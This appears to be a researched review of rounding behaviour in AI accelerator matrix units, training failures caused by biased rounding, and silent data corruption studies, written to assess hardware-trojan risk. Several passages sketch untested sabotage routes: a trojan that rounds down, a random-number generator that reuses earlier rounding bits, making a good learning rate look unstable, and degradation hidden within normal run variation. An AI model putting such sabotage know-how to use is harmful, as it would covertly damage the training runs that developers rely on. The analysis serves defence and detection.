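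In an example from Badash and colleagues, an A100 returned 0.0020 where an L40S returned 0, which doesn't fit the table. They report that the L40S's generation follows the A100's, and Khattak and Mikaitis found the two chips identical in FP16. The largest terms in the example are ±65,504, so the last of 24 fraction bits is worth 0.00195. Each of the two small products is 0.001, so both chips should return 0. An H100, with one more bit, should return 0.00195, which rounds to 0.0020. Perhaps the result came from another chip, or from a calculation that bypassed the Tensor Core. This is a guess, and NVIDIA publishes no rule that would settle it.

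### A genuine chip that rounds down

Rounding down is worse than truncation for sums of mixed sign, because its errors are all in the same direction. Xie and colleagues reported that AMD's MI300 generation rounds down at one point when it adds 16-bit products, and warned of notable errors and biases under certain conditions. Khattak and colleagues confirmed the behaviour with their own test inputs.

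The MI300 first adds a group of products, then rounds down when it aligns that sum with the running total. When the running total is the larger of the two, as it usually is, the unit keeps at least 31 fraction bits of the shifted sum. Rounding down then lowers the result by about 0.25u over 1,000 terms, compared with a random spread of 3u. Khattak and colleagues also describe the effect as not pronounced.

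Rounding down matters more when the running total is much smaller than the products. Suppose a group contains products of 1 and −1, which cancel, and the running total is −10⁻³⁰. By the published rules, the unit rounds the total down to the next multiple of 2⁻²⁴, which is about −0.00000006. If the total is +10⁻³⁰, it returns 0. AMD added a check to its FP8 instructions that sets such tiny totals to zero, which suggests that its engineers had noticed the problem.

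If a trojan made an H100 round down instead of truncating in step 3, it would lower the sum of 1,000 products by about 125u, whatever their signs. The size of u depends on the largest numbers in the sum, so when the terms nearly cancel, as they do in gradients near a minimum, 125u can be a sizeable fraction of the result.

The change to the circuit could be small. Computers usually store signed integers in two's complement, in which dropping the low bits rounds both positive and negative numbers down. If a circuit drops the bits first and applies the sign afterwards, it truncates, rounding toward zero. Swapping those two operations turns one kind of rounding into the other. Nobody has published such a trojan, and a designer could make the same swap by mistake or to save space.

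### The FP8 problem on Hopper

The best-known case of a matrix unit adding too coarsely involved no tampering. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 language model partly in FP8 on Hopper chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that the Tensor Cores aligned 32 products at a time, used only the highest 14 bits of each and truncated the rest. The accumulator had the same precision. A follow-up paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), gives 13 fraction bits, as do Xie and colleagues and Khattak and Mikaitis. The 14-bit figure may include the leading 1.

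For 4,096 positive products of similar size, these rules imply a loss of about 8%. Near the end of such a sum, the last bit kept is worth about a quarter of a typical product, and truncation removes half of that on average. The 8% is an estimate from the rules, not DeepSeek's own measurement. A sum with mixed signs would usually lose less in absolute terms, but the loss could be a larger share of the result if the result is small.

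To reduce this loss, DeepSeek's software moved the partial sum out of the Tensor Core after every 128 products and added it to an FP32 total on the general-purpose cores. By the same estimate, the loss then falls below 0.3%, because the running total inside the Tensor Core never gets large. In its technical report, DeepSeek credits this method with helping FP8 training succeed, but calls it a compromise forced by a hardware deficiency. The extra data movement slows the chip down, and DeepSeek asked hardware makers for more accurate accumulation.

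Khattak and Mikaitis found that on an H100, one instruction for multiplying FP8 matrices uses the coarse FP8 circuit, while another first converts the inputs to FP16 and uses the more accurate 16-bit circuit. The same inputs can therefore give two different answers, and a developer who saw this would need to check which instruction the software had used before suspecting the hardware.

*An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) reports that Intel's Gaudi accelerators always accumulate FP8 products in FP32. The MI300 keeps 24 fraction bits for this accumulation, and NVIDIA's Blackwell, the successor to Hopper, keeps 25, as many as it uses for 16-bit formats. Blackwell therefore doesn't have the shortage of bits that DeepSeek ran into, though it still truncates.

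### Nothing to measure a deviation against

Xie and colleagues say no public document specifies the exact arithmetic of these matrix units. Valpey and co-authors (2025), who formally modeled three Tensor Core generations, note that NVIDIA's manual for its low-level instructions doesn't specify the order of accumulation or the rounding. The Open Compute Project, an industry group, has standardized several low-precision number formats, but Khattak and Mikaitis say it doesn't standardize the arithmetic done with them.

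Tests like DeepSeek's can show a buyer that accumulation is inaccurate, but not why. The 13-bit FP8 accumulation was an ordinary design decision, even though it was undocumented, one-sided and harmful enough for a large customer to write its own workaround. The tests would have given the same numbers if a rogue engineer had narrowed the circuit as sabotage.

Reverse-engineered models fill part of the gap, but they describe what the tested chips do, not what their designers intended. An always-on alteration in the design would appear in every chip, and a researcher who fitted a model to those chips would include the alteration as one more rounding rule. Later chips would then match the model perfectly. Engineers call an error that is identical in all chips of a design a common-mode error.

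Tests can also miss rare behaviour. Two successive versions of Khattak and colleagues' model of the MI300 each matched the hardware on a million random FP16 inputs. A longer test of 1.25 million inputs found one mismatch, which led them to another rounding step. The final version matched on ten million inputs, from which they calculate, with very high confidence, that fewer than about 1.4 in a million inputs drawn the same way would disagree. These tests would almost certainly have missed an alteration triggered by a one-in-a-billion pattern.

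The models do help against tampering that affects only some chips. If a factory altered one batch, its chips would give different results from older chips of the same type, and the buyer could prove this by running the same inputs on both. An honest maker might have revised the circuit between batches, but the buyer could then ask the maker to explain the change.

NVIDIA and AMD could presumably take the missing rules from their own simulations and publish them. A buyer could then call any departure from the rules a defect without proving that it did harm. However, this would not expose an alteration already in the simulation.

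## Has a rounding bias ever wrecked a training run?

Yes, a rounding bias has wrecked training runs on chips that worked correctly. For more than two years, people who trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, reported that the loss sometimes fell normally for several thousand steps and then exploded. This happened when they combined BF16 with flash attention, a popular fast routine for one part of the network. Switching to FP32 or a slower routine prevented it, but nobody could explain why it happened. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, traced the explosion to rounding errors that kept the same sign. The case is evidence of what a small bias can do, but it involved no trojan, so any conclusion about tampering is an inference.

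### The calculation that failed

Attention lets each token (a word or part of a word) draw on the tokens before it. For each token, the layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. A score is the dot product of one token's query with another token's key. A function called softmax turns a token's scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1, and the token's output is the weighted average of the values. Each layer has several heads, which do this in parallel with their own weight matrices.

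To calculate softmax, the software subtracts a token's largest score from all of its scores and then takes exponentials. The largest score becomes 0, so its attention weight is exp(0), or exactly 1, and smaller scores give weights below 1. The software multiplies the weights by the values, adds up the products, and only then divides by the sum of the weights.

For a text of 1,024 tokens, each head has a table of about a million attention weights. Flash attention never stores the whole table. It processes the table in blocks, stores the output, and recalculates the attention weights in the backward pass.

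The backward pass also needs a correction term for each token, called δ. Suppose aⱼ measures how the loss would change if the token's output contained a little more of value j. The attention weights pⱼ must add up to 1, so more weight on one token means less on the others, and what counts is how aⱼ compares with the average:

gradient of score j = pⱼ(aⱼ − δ), where δ = Σ pⱼaⱼ.

Flash attention computes δ with a shortcut, taking the dot product of the stored output O with the gradient of the loss with respect to O. In exact arithmetic, this gives the same value. But if O contains a rounding error, δ usually does too, and that shifts all of the token's score gradients in the same direction.

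### Narrowing it down

Qiu and Yao reproduced the failure with a 12-layer GPT-2 on four NVIDIA A100s, using OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They recorded the order of the training batches in a failed run and reused it in every later run, so the data could not cause any differences. Then they changed one part of the calculation at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Process the whole sequence at once instead of in blocks | fails |
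| Use flash attention only in layer 2 | fails |
| Use standard attention only in layer 2 | stable |
| Calculate δ from the attention weights instead of from O | stable |
| Calculate O in FP32 and leave everything else as it was | stable |
| Calculate O in FP32 in only six of the 12 heads | stable |
| Calculate only the product of attention weights and values in FP32 | stable |

They had suspected layer 2 because the spectral norm (the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector) rose abnormally in its attention, and a few heads had much larger norms than the rest. To save time, they identified failing runs with an early-warning measure, so some runs marked "stable" in the table may not have trained to the end.

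The last row is the most specific. The chip adds the products in FP32, as usual, and rounds only the total to BF16, yet this rounding was somehow enough to destroy the run.

### How correct rounding errs in one direction

When an attention weight is exactly 1, its product with a value is the value itself, which has only the seven fraction bits of BF16. If two tokens tie for the highest score, the sum contains two such values. If those values also have the same sign and exponent, their sum has one more bit than BF16 can store. Dropping that bit loses nothing if it is 0, but if it is 1, the sum lies exactly halfway between two BF16 numbers. The standard rule then picks the neighbour whose last bit is 0, which over many sums rounds about half of these halfway cases up and half down.

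But the other tokens have small attention weights that are rarely exactly zero. In the feature that Qiu and Yao examined most closely, the values were mostly negative, so these small terms always pushed the total slightly past the halfway point in the negative direction. The sums were then no longer ties, and round-to-nearest correctly made each one more negative.

One addition in the paper has an exact result of −4.70399. The nearest BF16 numbers are −4.6875 and −4.71875, with a midpoint of −4.703125. The result is less than 0.001 past the midpoint, so the chip rounds it to −4.71875, an error of −0.0148. If the result had been exactly −4.703125, the tie rule would have rounded it to −4.6875, an error of about the same size in the other direction.

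If the extra bit is 1 half the time, the average error is about a quarter of an ulp. This estimate is derived from the rounding rule, not measured in the paper. It is 25 times the bias of 0.01 ulp in the earlier examples, but it affects only sums that meet all these conditions. In the blog post *Low-Precision Attention May Suffer from Biased Rounding Errors*, Su (2025), a researcher who worked on the Kimi K2 language model, calls the pattern surprising and explains that it requires two large numbers and a tiny one, all with the same sign. Few calculations regularly meet that condition, but attention does whenever it concentrates on a handful of tokens.

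### A direction that keeps coming back

The slightly too negative output was harmful mainly because the resulting errors in δ did not have random signs. In the features with the largest errors, the gradient with respect to O was also negative, so multiplying it by the negative output error gave a positive error in δ. Qiu and Yao added up the errors in δ over all tokens for 100 steps shortly before the explosion, and the sum was consistently positive.

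The next link in the chain is the matrix that produces the queries. If e is the error in one token's δ, the error in this matrix's gradient is

−α Σ e · k̄ᵀx,

where the sum runs over all tokens, x is the token's input to the layer, k̄ is the average of the keys under the token's attention weights, and α is a fixed scaling factor. Each token therefore contributes a small matrix k̄ᵀx, multiplied by its own error e.

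Qiu and Yao found that these matrices were very similar. For example, tokens 50 and 718 produced matrices with the same prominent columns at steps 6,610 and 6,619. The matrices' contributions therefore added up, whereas those of unrelated matrices would mostly have fallen on different entries or cancelled, even with e always positive. To a good approximation, the total error was one recurring matrix multiplied by a positive number. The optimizer subtracts the gradient, so it kept adding a small multiple of that matrix to the weights.

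That made the spectral norm grow, and the activations grew with it until the loss exploded. The number of tokens with tied top scores had also begun to rise before then. Larger query weights produce larger scores, which tend to concentrate attention further, so the process probably reinforced itself.

A rounding error of less than half an ulp can thus destroy a run if its effect keeps the same sign and the same direction in the weights. An attacker planting a trojan would not need to know the harmful direction, because in this case it came from the network. But the attacker also could not choose that direction, and a bias might do almost nothing if it doesn't coincide with a recurring one. Both points about trojans are inferences from an accidental failure.

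### The fix and what it proves

Subtracting the same number from all of a token's scores leaves the softmax result unchanged in exact arithmetic. Qiu and Yao used this to avoid attention weights of exactly 1. When two or more scores tie for a positive maximum, their version subtracts a multiple of it, such as twice the maximum. If the tied maximum is negative, it subtracts nothing. With a tied maximum of 3, for example, subtracting 6 makes the largest attention weight before normalization exp(−3), or about 0.05. The product of that weight and a value then has more fraction bits, and the rounding errors no longer favour one direction.

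They say a small fixed offset would not work, because the attention weights would then all round in the same direction and bring the bias back.

With the fix, the same GPT-2 trained for 600,000 steps without exploding, with both AdamW and Muon, a newer optimizer. A larger GPT-2 trained for 100,000 steps. The fix changes only the rounding, so its success is good evidence that rounding caused the explosion. The evidence for the recurring matrix is weaker, because it comes mainly from inspecting selected tokens and steps, and no experiment removed the matrix while keeping the rounding bias.

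Qiu and Yao report consistent findings on an NVIDIA A100, an NVIDIA RTX 4090 and a Huawei Ascend 910B, so a defective chip or tampering at one company is very unlikely to be the cause. The bias came from ordinary rounding rules applied correctly to unusual data. A harmful one-sided error in a run therefore does not by itself show that anyone altered the hardware.

The paper studies one failure in GPT-2, and Qiu and Yao say they do not know how far their explanation extends to larger models, other architectures or FP8. They found similar recurring matrices and tied scores in Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model, but do not claim that it would fail. Even small models don't always fail. Qiu and Yao cite an earlier study in which roughly 10% of GPT-2 runs diverged in pure BF16 and none did in TF32, which has three more fraction bits.

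Su says the problems resembled some that appeared while training Kimi K2, where they also began in the second attention layer. But he doubts that rounding is the only cause, because it doesn't explain why only certain layers fail or why Muon seems more prone to runaway scores than Adam. He also asks whether the concentrated attention causes the collapse or is an early symptom of it. In a healthy small model he checked, the most attended token received less than 20% of the attention on average, far from the near-ties at the top that the mechanism needs. If the bias appears only once a model is already unhealthy, preventing it might stop the explosion without making the model healthy.

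### A second failure with a different source

A failure reported in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) partly confirms the diagnosis. They trained a 450-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens with FlashAttention-3, a newer version of the routine. Training looked healthy for 25 billion tokens. Then the gradient grew a thousandfold, and the final loss was 0.2 nats (the usual unit of loss) higher than in an identical run with FP32 attention. Nothing overflowed, and the software issued no warning.

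The researchers froze the model at 33.6 billion tokens and recalculated the gradients, keeping the forward pass bit-for-bit identical. The gradient norm was 5,354. It fell to 20 when they supplied a correctly calculated output O to two of the 24 layers. So the error again entered mainly through the stored output and δ.

The rounding error in O had a different source. The software scaled each score and subtracted the maximum in one fused operation, which is normally more accurate because it rounds once instead of twice. But the software had already rounded the scaled maximum, so the top score minus itself was not exactly zero, and its attention weight was not exactly 1. In Qiu and Yao's account, attention weights of exactly 1 are the problem. The models and software differ, so both accounts could be right.

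Correcting the subtraction prevented the explosion but did not make the gradients accurate. In the two affected layers, the median error of the query gradient was still 219% of the gradient's size because of a second rounding step. A token's score gradients should add up to zero, so that moving all the keys by the same amount has no effect, but they may not after the software rounds them to BF16.

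Chen and colleagues give an example with four keys. The exact score gradients are 1.0029, −1, −0.0029 and 0, which add up to zero. BF16 rounds the first to 1, so the sum becomes −0.0029. All four keys have 65,536 as their first coordinate, and the scaling factor is 1/8, so the first coordinate of the query gradient comes out as −24 instead of 0. The example is artificial, but keys did become large late in the real run.

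The repaired run finished without exploding, and its loss was only 0.01 to 0.02 nats above the FP32 run's. Yet typical scores in the two layers had reached about 40,000 to 50,000, compared with less than 10 in the FP32 run. Restoring the zero sum brought the gradients and the final loss into line with FP32, but made each step take 4.7% longer. A saboteur would have more reason to imitate the repaired run than the explosion, because nobody looking at its loss curve would have had much reason to investigate.

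When Chen and colleagues trained a model in this setting using the released code for Qiu and Yao's fix, it stalled early, at a loss of about 2.3. Once scores are large, subtracting twice the maximum makes all the attention weights so small that their sum falls below a minimum value built into the code, and rounding dominates the output. This confirms that the fix is narrow but doesn't refute the original diagnosis.

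The result also depends on the model. The 450-million-parameter network combined its layers in an unusual way and lacked the normalization of queries and keys that many developers add for stability. In smaller, conventional transformers at a normal learning rate, the rounding in attention changed the whole gradient by less than 1%. Those models became unstable when Chen and colleagues quadrupled the learning rate. But at the one gradient peak they checked in detail, FP32 arithmetic gave almost the same huge gradient, so the instability had some other cause.

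### The size of the error is a poor guide

The clearest test of alignment held the size of the error fixed. In *Backward-State Policy Is Part of the Learning Algorithm*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that measured the matrix units, trained 390-million-parameter models with a simulated FP8 backward pass for attention. The forward pass rounded the attention output O stochastically. One run reused that rounded copy to calculate δ. Another used a new stochastic rounding of the unrounded O, with separate random numbers. Both copies were equally accurate on average.

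The run that reused the output failed, with a final loss of 7.314. The run with the new rounding reached 3.256, the same as a control that calculated δ without O. Two more pairs of runs gave the same outcome.

The loss depends on the rounded output, so the gradient can be correlated with the output's rounding error. The error in δ is the gradient times that rounding error, and a product of correlated numbers need not average to zero, even when the rounding errors themselves do. But the new rounding is independent of the gradient, so its errors cancel over time.

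NVIDIA's FP8 attention software, which rounds to nearest, also failed in all three runs that Xie and colleagues tried with different random seeds. Without changing its backward pass, they then replaced only the stored output with a stochastically rounded copy in the same format. All three runs trained normally and finished within 0.01 nats of BF16.

This suggests a form of tampering that a test for biased rounding would miss. If a training recipe relies on rounding again with new random bits in the backward pass, an altered random-number generator could supply the earlier bits instead. Each rounding would still be right on average, but the run would be back in the configuration that failed. Nobody has tried this, and it would work only if the circuit could match each new rounding to the earlier one.

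Checking a single training step may not be enough either. *FLAMIA* (2026), a study of low-precision attention on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, found that small mismatches in the calculation could destabilize training even when the gradients from one step were very similar to the correct ones. A buyer who compared one step's gradients from a suspect chip and a trusted one, and accepted close agreement rather than requiring identical bits, could approve a chip that would ruin a long run.

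## What happens when training runs on faulty chips?

Most training runs on faulty chips finish with a normal-looking loss, but a few are ruined. This finding comes from experiments that trained language models on faulty hardware and on sound hardware with simulated faults. The experiments are the closest measured substitute for a trojan, because faults and trojans can both make a circuit return wrong numbers without signalling an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption (SDC). None of the chips tested had a known trojan, so anything below about tampering is an inference.

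SDC occurs regularly in large training runs. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's estimate that an SDC event occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to SDC. On 16,000 GPUs, that is about one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours. Meta's figure includes only faults that stopped the run and that engineers traced to SDC, so the true rate is probably higher.

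### How far a broken chip resembles a tampered one

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from the clusters of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. About a quarter of the defects appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared only after about a year of use. When the researchers replayed the workload that had raised an alarm, some GPUs produced errors every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays. The errors also depended on the input data, much as they would in a chip with a triggered trojan, so a GPU could pass a general stress test and still fail on a particular training job.

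Accidental faults differ from trojans in other ways. Wear determines which bit breaks, whereas an attacker would choose the bit for its effect. A defect usually affects one device, while a trojan in the design would be in all of them. Researchers mainly study faults that caused a failed test or raised an alarm, which favours large errors over the small, steady ones that a careful attacker would want. The faults may also be in different circuits from the ones an attacker would target. Zheng and colleagues found that the units for complex mathematical functions failed more often than the Tensor Cores.

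Accidental faults could therefore overstate the harm from a trojan, because their errors are often huge, or understate it, because nobody aimed them.

### Fifteen faulty nodes

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 nodes (servers with several accelerators each) that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of SDC. They paired each with a healthy node and trained identical models on both. Their compiler fixed the order of every operation, and healthy nodes always produced identical results, so any difference within a pair came from SDC. They compared the nodes at three levels to separate an error's immediate effect from its later consequences.

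| Level | What they corrected along the way | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| One block of a layer | the output of every block | 2.9% of the values from attention were wrong |
| One optimizer step | the weights, after every step | gradient error of 5.1% |
| A whole training period | nothing | weights drifted apart, loss almost identical |

At the level of single blocks, three of the 15 nodes made no errors, and most of the others corrupted only a tiny fraction of the values. The errors varied widely in size. On Node 9, the average relative error at one point in the backward pass exceeded a trillion, while on Node 15 the average relative error never exceeded 1.8%, or a few ulps in BF16.

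The gradients were more accurate than one would expect from those numbers. Ma and colleagues divided the size of the gradient error by the size of the correct gradient and recorded the highest ratio on each node. It was 5.1% on Node 11 and below 2% on 12 of the 15 nodes. A likely reason for the difference is that a relative error can be enormous when the correct value is almost zero, and such values contribute little to the gradient.

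In the third experiment, the models trained for 2,500 steps without any correction. Their loss curves were nearly identical to those from healthy nodes, but their weights moved steadily away from the healthy nodes' weights. Node 13 matched its healthy partner exactly for 450 steps, then drifted quickly after its first error.

On most nodes the weights drifted at similar rates, although some nodes made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the shape of the loss surface probably sets the rate and that SDC only starts the drift. Once two runs differ at all, they compute slightly different gradients and their weights move apart, much as they would with different random seeds. The distance between two sets of weights is therefore a poor measure of harm. Biased rounding, by contrast, produces drift in one direction.

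The faults caused serious harm when the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an already trained language model, on sets of multiple-choice questions. On CosmosQA, a reading comprehension test, the healthy node reached 90.8% accuracy, and a healthy run with the training data in a different order reached 89.5%. Most of the faulty nodes reached similar accuracy. The loss spiked on a few of them and usually recovered, but on Node 6 it spiked near the end of the run, and the resulting model scored zero. Random guessing would have got some answers right, so the model had presumably stopped giving usable answers.

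Node 6's other results gave no sign that this run would fail. Its gradient error had never exceeded 0.4%, and on OpenbookQA, another question set, it produced a slightly better model than the healthy node did. Node 11, which had the worst gradient error, still reached 90.6% on CosmosQA. A single large error at a bad moment seems to have ruined Node 6's run. An attacker could use a trigger to choose that moment, but the resulting score of zero would be obvious.

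Each model in these experiments trained entirely on one faulty node, with no healthy nodes to dilute the errors. In that respect, the experiments are closer to a trojan than a production accident is.

### Stable runs absorb faults

Pei, Lausen and Karypis, three of the same researchers, then asked why the same hardware harms some runs and not others. In *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* (2025), they trained a language model for 5,000 steps on 12 faulty nodes and varied the learning rate and β₂, two settings that affect stability. β₂ controls how slowly Adam's average of squared gradients changes.

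| Learning rate | β₂ | Loss on a healthy node | Worst faulty node | Nodes more than 0.5% worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.95 | 2.675 | +0.17% | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 2.635 | +0.32% | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | 2.613 | diverged | 5 |
| 0.0005 | 0.99 | 2.704 | +0.27% | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 0.999 | 2.758 | +3.08% | 6 |

The highest learning rate produced the best model on healthy hardware but the worst problems on faulty hardware. This suggests a subtle form of sabotage, though no experiment has tested it. If a trojan made the best setting look unstable, a developer would probably switch to the next-best one and accept a loss of 2.635 instead of 2.613. The developer would still get a working model and would have an ordinary explanation for the failed attempt.

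The early part of a run was the most sensitive to faults. When Pei and colleagues trained the first 2,000 steps on a healthy node and then moved to the faulty nodes, still at the high learning rate, the worst loss was only 0.05% above normal. But with a learning rate of 0.002 and β₂ at 0.99, five faulty nodes did noticeably worse even though they took over after 3,000 healthy steps.

Larger models could also trigger errors that smaller ones did not, so a chip that passes a test on a small model may still fail on a large one. Node 10 made no errors on the standard model, but on a wider one its gradients spiked and the calculation eventually returned NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid operation). Skipping the steps that contained a NaN did not prevent the run from diverging after 1,500 steps. Pei and colleagues suggest that the wider model put more load on the hardware, or that its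 more extreme values were easier to corrupt into NaN.

### The size of the error

Tests on faulty nodes are realistic, but researchers cannot choose which bit goes wrong. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) chose which bits to flip on a healthy NVIDIA L40S. Their software changed an input just before a matrix instruction ran and restored it afterwards, so the error spread as it would from a real fault. They trained a 60-million-parameter model for 1,000 steps in BF16, with faults in about one step in ten.

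Only flips of exponent bits had a measurable effect in this first experiment, not flips of the sign bit or fraction bits. Flipping the lowest exponent bit doubles or halves a number, and flipping the next three changes it by factors of 4, 16 and 256. The loss rose noticeably only when the factor was 256 or more, and flipping any of the three highest exponent bits produced NaN.

The frequency of the fault also mattered. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped a high exponent bit in one routine of the backward pass at four rates. Without faults, the final loss was 4.30.

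| Steps with a fault | Final loss |
|---|---|
| every step | 7.38 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |

Training can recover between faults if they are far enough apart. In longer runs of 10,000 steps, with a burst of faults about every 100 steps, each burst set the model back roughly 30 to 40 steps.

Gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient whenever its norm exceeds a limit, prevented most of the worst damage. But an attacker might be able to exploit it. If one corrupted value makes the norm infinite, clipping divides by infinity and sets every gradient to zero, so the optimizer moves the weights using only what it has stored from earlier gradients. In a run on thousands of chips, one bad value could waste the work of every chip for that step. Altenbernd and colleagues point out this risk but tested only a single GPU. An infinite gradient norm would also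 be easy to notice.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, provide more direct evidence that the size of the errors causes the damage. They trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and introduced 813 faults over about 800 steps. Each fault flipped four random bits in each of ten values, and together the faults raised the final loss by 0.017. They then multiplied the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divided the gradients by 2¹⁵ afterwards, which leaves a correct update unchanged. With this scaling, the same faults raised the final loss by 0.0003.

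The reason is how BF16 stores exponents. In a gradient of 2⁻²⁰, a particular exponent bit is 0, and flipping it makes the number 65,536 times larger. After multiplication by 2¹⁵, the gradient is 2⁻⁵ and that bit is 1, so the same flip makes the number 65,536 times smaller. The scaling turned many enormous errors into small ones without removing any of the faults, and over 95% of the damage disappeared, both here and on a second model.

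### Seven thousand simulated defects

Tyagi and colleagues simulated permanent defects in the H100's actual circuit design and recorded which output bits each defect corrupted. They kept only the defects that escaped the chip's own error checks, then replayed the corruption patterns in software while training two small GPT-2 models on 16 H100s. They injected the errors on one GPU and left the other 15 healthy. They completed 7,664 runs.

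The researchers measured quality by perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which was 28.54 without faults. Because perplexity varied by up to 1% between healthy runs, they counted smaller changes as no change. For the smaller model, outcomes depended heavily on the number format.

| Format | Unchanged | Perplexity off by more than 1% | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
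| FP8 | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

FP8 runs either crashed or finished with little damage. FP16 runs crashed least often but produced the most damaged models among the runs that finished. With a fault in every step, the median FP16 run had a perplexity of 28.58, almost the same as a run without faults, but the worst 5% had a perplexity above 192. Tyagi and colleagues attribute the extra crashes in BF16 and FP8 to a narrower range of values. This cannot be right for BF16, whose range is far wider than FP16's, so the cause remains unclear.

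These faults often flip high-order bits, whereas a rounding trojan would alter the lowest bit, which in FP8 is still worth up to an eighth of the number. The table may therefore mislead readers about tampering, because it makes FP8 look like a poor place to degrade a model quietly.

Fault rates and timing had effects similar to those in the other studies. Faults in up to 1% of steps did not measurably change perplexity, but rates of 5% and above caused damage. Faults did more harm when they began at step 2,571 than at step 5,142 or 7,713.

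### Forward pass or backward pass

The studies disagree about where an error does the most harm. Altenbernd and colleagues found that the forward pass was fairly robust to errors and that almost all lasting damage came from the backward pass. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the forward outputs were among the most harmful. At matched fault rates, about 60% of runs with these errors crashed, and a similar share crashed when the errors were in the gradients that one layer passes to the layer below. Errors in the weight gradients mostly corrected themselves.

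Averaging explains part of the disagreement. Tyagi and colleagues averaged the weight gradients over 16 GPUs, which shrank an error on one GPU to a sixteenth of its size. Errors in the other two places had already spread through the layers before the averaging. Altenbernd and colleagues used one GPU, so they did no averaging. Weight gradients may therefore be less safe than they appear when every chip has a trojan.

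The results for the forward pass are harder to reconcile. One group flipped single inputs to a multiplication, and the rest of the sum can dilute the effect of such a flip. The other group corrupted whole patches of the output. That might explain why the results differ, but nobody has tested both kinds of fault in the same setup.

Xia and colleagues offer another explanation, that some parts of the forward pass are fragile and others are robust. In two small models, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 values in 1% of steps, targeting one part of one layer at a time. They recorded the largest rise in the loss and the rise remaining at the end.

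Errors in the attention values and in the feed-forward part of the layer caused the largest immediate jumps in the loss, but later steps mostly repaired them. Errors in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the largest deviation at the end. Queries and keys affect the output only through softmax, so even extreme scores leave the output at a normal size. However, they make the layer attend to the wrong tokens, and the network learns from the result.

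The pattern held when Xia and colleagues chose a different layer, made the faults ten times rarer or changed the number of corrupted values. But the runs ended only about 800 to 950 steps after the start. The standard for comparison was also strict, since clean runs differed in final loss by less than 0.0005. A deviation can be many times larger than that and still be small in practice.

The same part of the network was at fault in the GPT-2 failure with flash attention, where a rounding error damaged the matrix that produces the queries. The errors were very different, so this may be a coincidence, but it is still a reason to think that errors in attention scores easily go unnoticed, because softmax keeps their immediate effects small.

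Tyagi and colleagues also found that in some runs with faults in the backward pass, the weights drifted while the loss curve remained indistinguishable from that of a healthy run. These models did somewhat worse than healthy ones on a reading test based on children's books and on a test of pronoun resolution. Some of that gap could be ordinary variation, and drifting weights alone do not prove harm.

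### Why small errors looked harmless

Altenbernd and colleagues saw no effect from flipped fraction bits, yet rounding errors destroyed the GPT-2 run. This is especially puzzling because the rounding errors were smaller. A rounding error is at most half an ulp, while a flipped fraction bit changes a BF16 number by 1 to 64 ulps.

| | Flipped fraction bits | Rounding in flash attention |
|---|---|---|
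| Sign | up if the bit was 0, down if it was 1 | consistently the same |
| Persistence | one step in ten, on very few inputs | whenever top attention scores tied |
| Alignment | on whatever the circuit is multiplying | along one recurring matrix |
| Duration | 1,000 steps | several thousand steps |

In a rough calculation, random changes of 1 ulp in 100 of 1,000 steps typically leave a sum off by about 10 ulps. A steady bias of a quarter of an ulp per step adds up to about 1,650 ulps over the roughly 6,600 steps before the GPT-2 run failed. These figures are only illustrative, because a real network is not a single sum.

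The flip experiment was also too limited to settle the question. It altered one thread's inputs in one of the GPU's many processors, in one instruction out of five and one step out of ten. That is fewer than one input in 100,000, whereas an always-on alteration would affect all of them. Even sixteenfold errors had no noticeable effect at that rate, so the lack of a visible effect from flipping fraction bits is weak evidence that such errors are harmless. The experiment also ended after 1,000 steps, when the GPT-2 run would still have looked healthy, and the later runs of 10,000 steps flipped only exponent bits.

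Flipping a bit also differs from many real defects, which hold the bit at a fixed value. If the lowest fraction bit is stuck at 0, positive numbers come out either correct or too low, and the average error is half an ulp, the same as for truncation. This makes a stuck low bit the natural fault most similar to a rounding trojan. Tyagi and colleagues simulated stuck bits in the circuit, but their training software replays the results as flips, which can raise or lower a value. The replay may therefore have lost the one-sidedness that matters most here. They also report their results by format, rate, timing and phase, but not by bit, so the effect of their low-order faults is unknown.

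None of these studies tested small errors that always have the same sign, on every chip, for the length of a real training run. The closest is Fitzgibbon and Felix's work on stochastic rounding with too few random bits, but their models had no master copy of the weights.

The missing experiment could be run on healthy GPUs, using software to round the output of every matrix product slightly downwards for tens of thousands of training steps. The outcome is hard to predict because nobody knows how often the same direction would recur in a modern model, as it did in GPT-2.

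## How much harm could hide in normal variation between runs?

A trojan that wasted a tenth of a large run's compute would probably raise the final loss by about 0.01 or less. The gap might be visible if the developer could compare the run with an identical one on chips without the trojan. But developers of large models usually have only a forecast to compare against, and the gap would probably be too small to notice that way. Nobody has tested this with a real trojan, so the estimates below are inferences from clean runs and published scaling laws.

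A trojan could degrade the model slowly, without a spike in the loss, and the run would finish on time with a model a little worse than it should have been.

### What a developer can compare a run with

A small run takes little enough compute that the developer can repeat it, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and often the order of the data. The differences between the results show how much runs vary by chance.

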